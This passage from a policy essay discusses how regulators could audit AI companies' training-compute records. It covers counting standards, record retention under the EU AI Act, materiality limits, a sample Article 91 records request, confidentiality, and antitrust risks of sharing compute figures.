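Two auditors with the same logs can reach different totals if they follow different counting rules. The Commission's guidelines give a rule for counting cumulative training compute, but there is no equivalent for the share of compute a company devotes to safety or for its internal use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for a general compute accounting standard, comparing it to the generally accepted principles that let a company combine its financial accounts even if it uses several banks. Compute records can be inconsistent even between divisions of one company, which makes them hard to audit.

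CSET wants standards bodies such as NIST and ISO to work with companies that already track their compute, and suggests that cloud providers issue usage reports in a common format. A common format would help most with models trained on several clusters, because an auditor could combine the reports without first checking whether each provider counted idle chips or restarts the same way.

A standard should specify what each entry contains, such as chip type, GPU-hours and starting checkpoint, rather than define a single total. Lawmakers could then choose which entries to add up for each law. CSET, for example, also wants to measure carbon emissions and unequal access to compute, which requires counting failed experiments that the Commission's rule leaves out.

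The records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. Under the EU regulation, the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach, or after the end of a continuing one. Investigative steps restart this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. Suppose a company fails to notify the Commission of a model and withdraws it in 2029. If the Commission treats the failure as continuing until then, it could still fine the company in 2034, and possibly in 2039. A scheduler that deletes job records after six months would have deleted the evidence by then. SB 53 requires companies that redact published documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep the underlying logs.

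Job records take up very little storage. At two kilobytes each, records of the 450,000 jobs that the earlier example cluster runs in ninety days would take up about 0.9 gigabytes. A five-terabyte checkpoint is more than 5,000 times as large. A retention duty could therefore cover every job record, with its script and checkpoint hashes, but only a few of the checkpoints.

An audit of how a company divides its compute can cover a fixed period, such as a quarter, but an audit of a model has to go back to the first job in its lineage.

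The auditor also needs a materiality limit, the largest error that can remain without changing the conclusion. A fixed percentage doesn't work well for legal thresholds, because the acceptable error depends on how far the reported total is from the threshold. Suppose a company reports six million GPU-hours for a model. At the rate used in the earlier examples, the European threshold is about 6.94 million, so an error of 940,000 GPU-hours, or 16%, would change the model's legal status. The Commission's 30% margin for estimates would be too wide here. For a model with 20 million reported GPU-hours, even a 30% error wouldn't bring the total below the threshold.

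Finally, a named auditor should sign an opinion that states a conclusion. If the audit concerns a threshold, the auditor should conclude that the total is above it, that it is below it, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. The auditor should also state the counting rule and list any records the company withheld or redacted. Without a signature, it is harder to hold anyone responsible when an auditor misses something obvious.

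### A request for one training run

Suppose the Commission doubts the company's figure of six million GPU-hours. A request under Article 91 could begin like this:

> The Commission requests the records below under Article 91(1) of the AI Act, to determine whether model M-7 has reached 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The request covers every job that contributed to the released weights, on any cluster and at any date. Please reply within 30 days. Article 101 provides for fines if the reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

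| Records | Test |
|---|---|
| Hash of the released weights, and a list of the checkpoints and datasets behind them | Trace every path back to random weights or an outside model |
| Scheduler entries for all jobs on the list, including restarts and archives, with the export command | Add up the GPU-hours and look for missing restarts |
| Scripts and settings for the 20 largest jobs and 59 others that the Commission chooses | Compare each job's label with what its program did |
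| Step times, number format, active parameters and token counts | Recalculate MFU and compare the two estimates of training compute |
| Token counts for all non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples | Calculate the forward passes and add them to the total |
| Chip inventory, cloud bills and downtime records for the period | Reconcile capacity with use, and explain any remainder above 940,000 GPU-hours |
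| Backups or hashes of the job log from before the request | Look for entries that someone changed or deleted |
| Names of two engineers who worked on the run | Interview them separately about gaps and unclear labels |

The limit of 940,000 GPU-hours applies to all errors combined, so the Commission would have to lower it if other tests had already found missing compute. It would also need to convert GPU-hours from different types of chip to a common rate.

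Companies would probably object most to the chip inventory, because it reveals their total capacity. The Commission could limit the inventory to the clusters that trained M-7, but then it couldn't detect a cluster the company had left out. As a compromise, the Commission could start with the declared clusters and request the full inventory only if the lineage had gaps or the two compute estimates disagreed.

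The interviews may save the most time. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who told Krywko he had audited about 30 AI companies, said that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor could spend days working out from the log that "run7_main" and "r7b" are the same run on two clusters, while an engineer might explain it in a minute.

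### Trade secrets, security and privacy

A job log would reveal more to competitors than a published compute split, including which experiments a company repeated. On-site inspection reduces this risk because the auditor reads the log on the company's computer and leaves with totals and notes, but no copy. The company should give the regulator a hash of the log at the same time, in case someone later disputes the result.

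Inspectors can still remember what they saw. Barring them from working at two companies at once would limit leaks, but few organisations have the necessary skills, and METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It would be more practical for one organisation to assign a separate team to each company. The teams could use the same methods without exchanging records, although someone would still have to check that their results were comparable.

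Companies could also file the records confidentially. Under the EU regulation, the Commission can disclose business secrets from its proceedings only under specific rules. Companies may have to mark their secrets and provide a version without them. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

These rules also protect other companies' records. If a cloud provider's log did not match an AI developer's figures, the Commission could show the full log to the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts, but not to the developer's employees. The developer could then challenge the evidence without learning about the provider's other customers.

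The logs are also sensitive for security reasons, because commands and scripts can reveal machine names and storage locations, and engineers sometimes type passwords into them. The company should remove passwords before an inspection and record where it did so. It should avoid giving an auditor permanent remote access, since anyone who stole the auditor's credentials could use it.

Job records also show when each employee worked and what they submitted. A company can replace each name with a code that stays the same throughout the log. The auditor can still see that one person submitted 40 related jobs, and can ask for the name only if it matters. Gateway logs may contain customers' private text, but calculating compute requires only token counts and model names.

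Most of the burden comes from reconstructing records that nobody kept at the time. Reviewing the 79 jobs in the model request would take one person about six weeks at three hours each. Finding the starting checkpoint for hundreds of old jobs could take far longer if the company hadn't recorded the hashes.

### Antitrust risk

Competition law becomes relevant when companies learn how their rivals divide their compute. A company that knew a competitor had moved half its chips from research to customer service could safely slow its own research. Holland & Knight explain that American courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, and that a safety justification is unlikely to change that. If an agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. If companies exchanged compute figures while discussing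 a slowdown, a court could treat the exchange as evidence of a bare agreement to restrict output.

Embedded evaluators avoid much of this risk because each company can invite them without coordinating with anyone. Filing figures with a regulator is also safer than sending them to a competitor. The regulator could publish only industry totals, but these don't hide much when there are few companies. If three companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to get the sum of the other two. If one of those two has already published its figure, the company doing the subtraction can also work out the other's.

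US antitrust agencies used to offer guidance on sharing data in health care, which other industries also followed. The agencies generally considered an exchange safe if a third party collected the data, the figures were at least three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any total. They withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection. The conditions would still be a sensible starting point, but an exchange among frontier AI companies might fail the last one, because a single company could easily account for more than a quarter of the compute.

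Dean and Larsen's proposal to publish each company's split every two weeks would meet almost none of these conditions. A regulator could instead receive the detailed figures promptly, act on them straight away, and publish them after three or six months. The delay would make the figures less useful for coordinating research plans.
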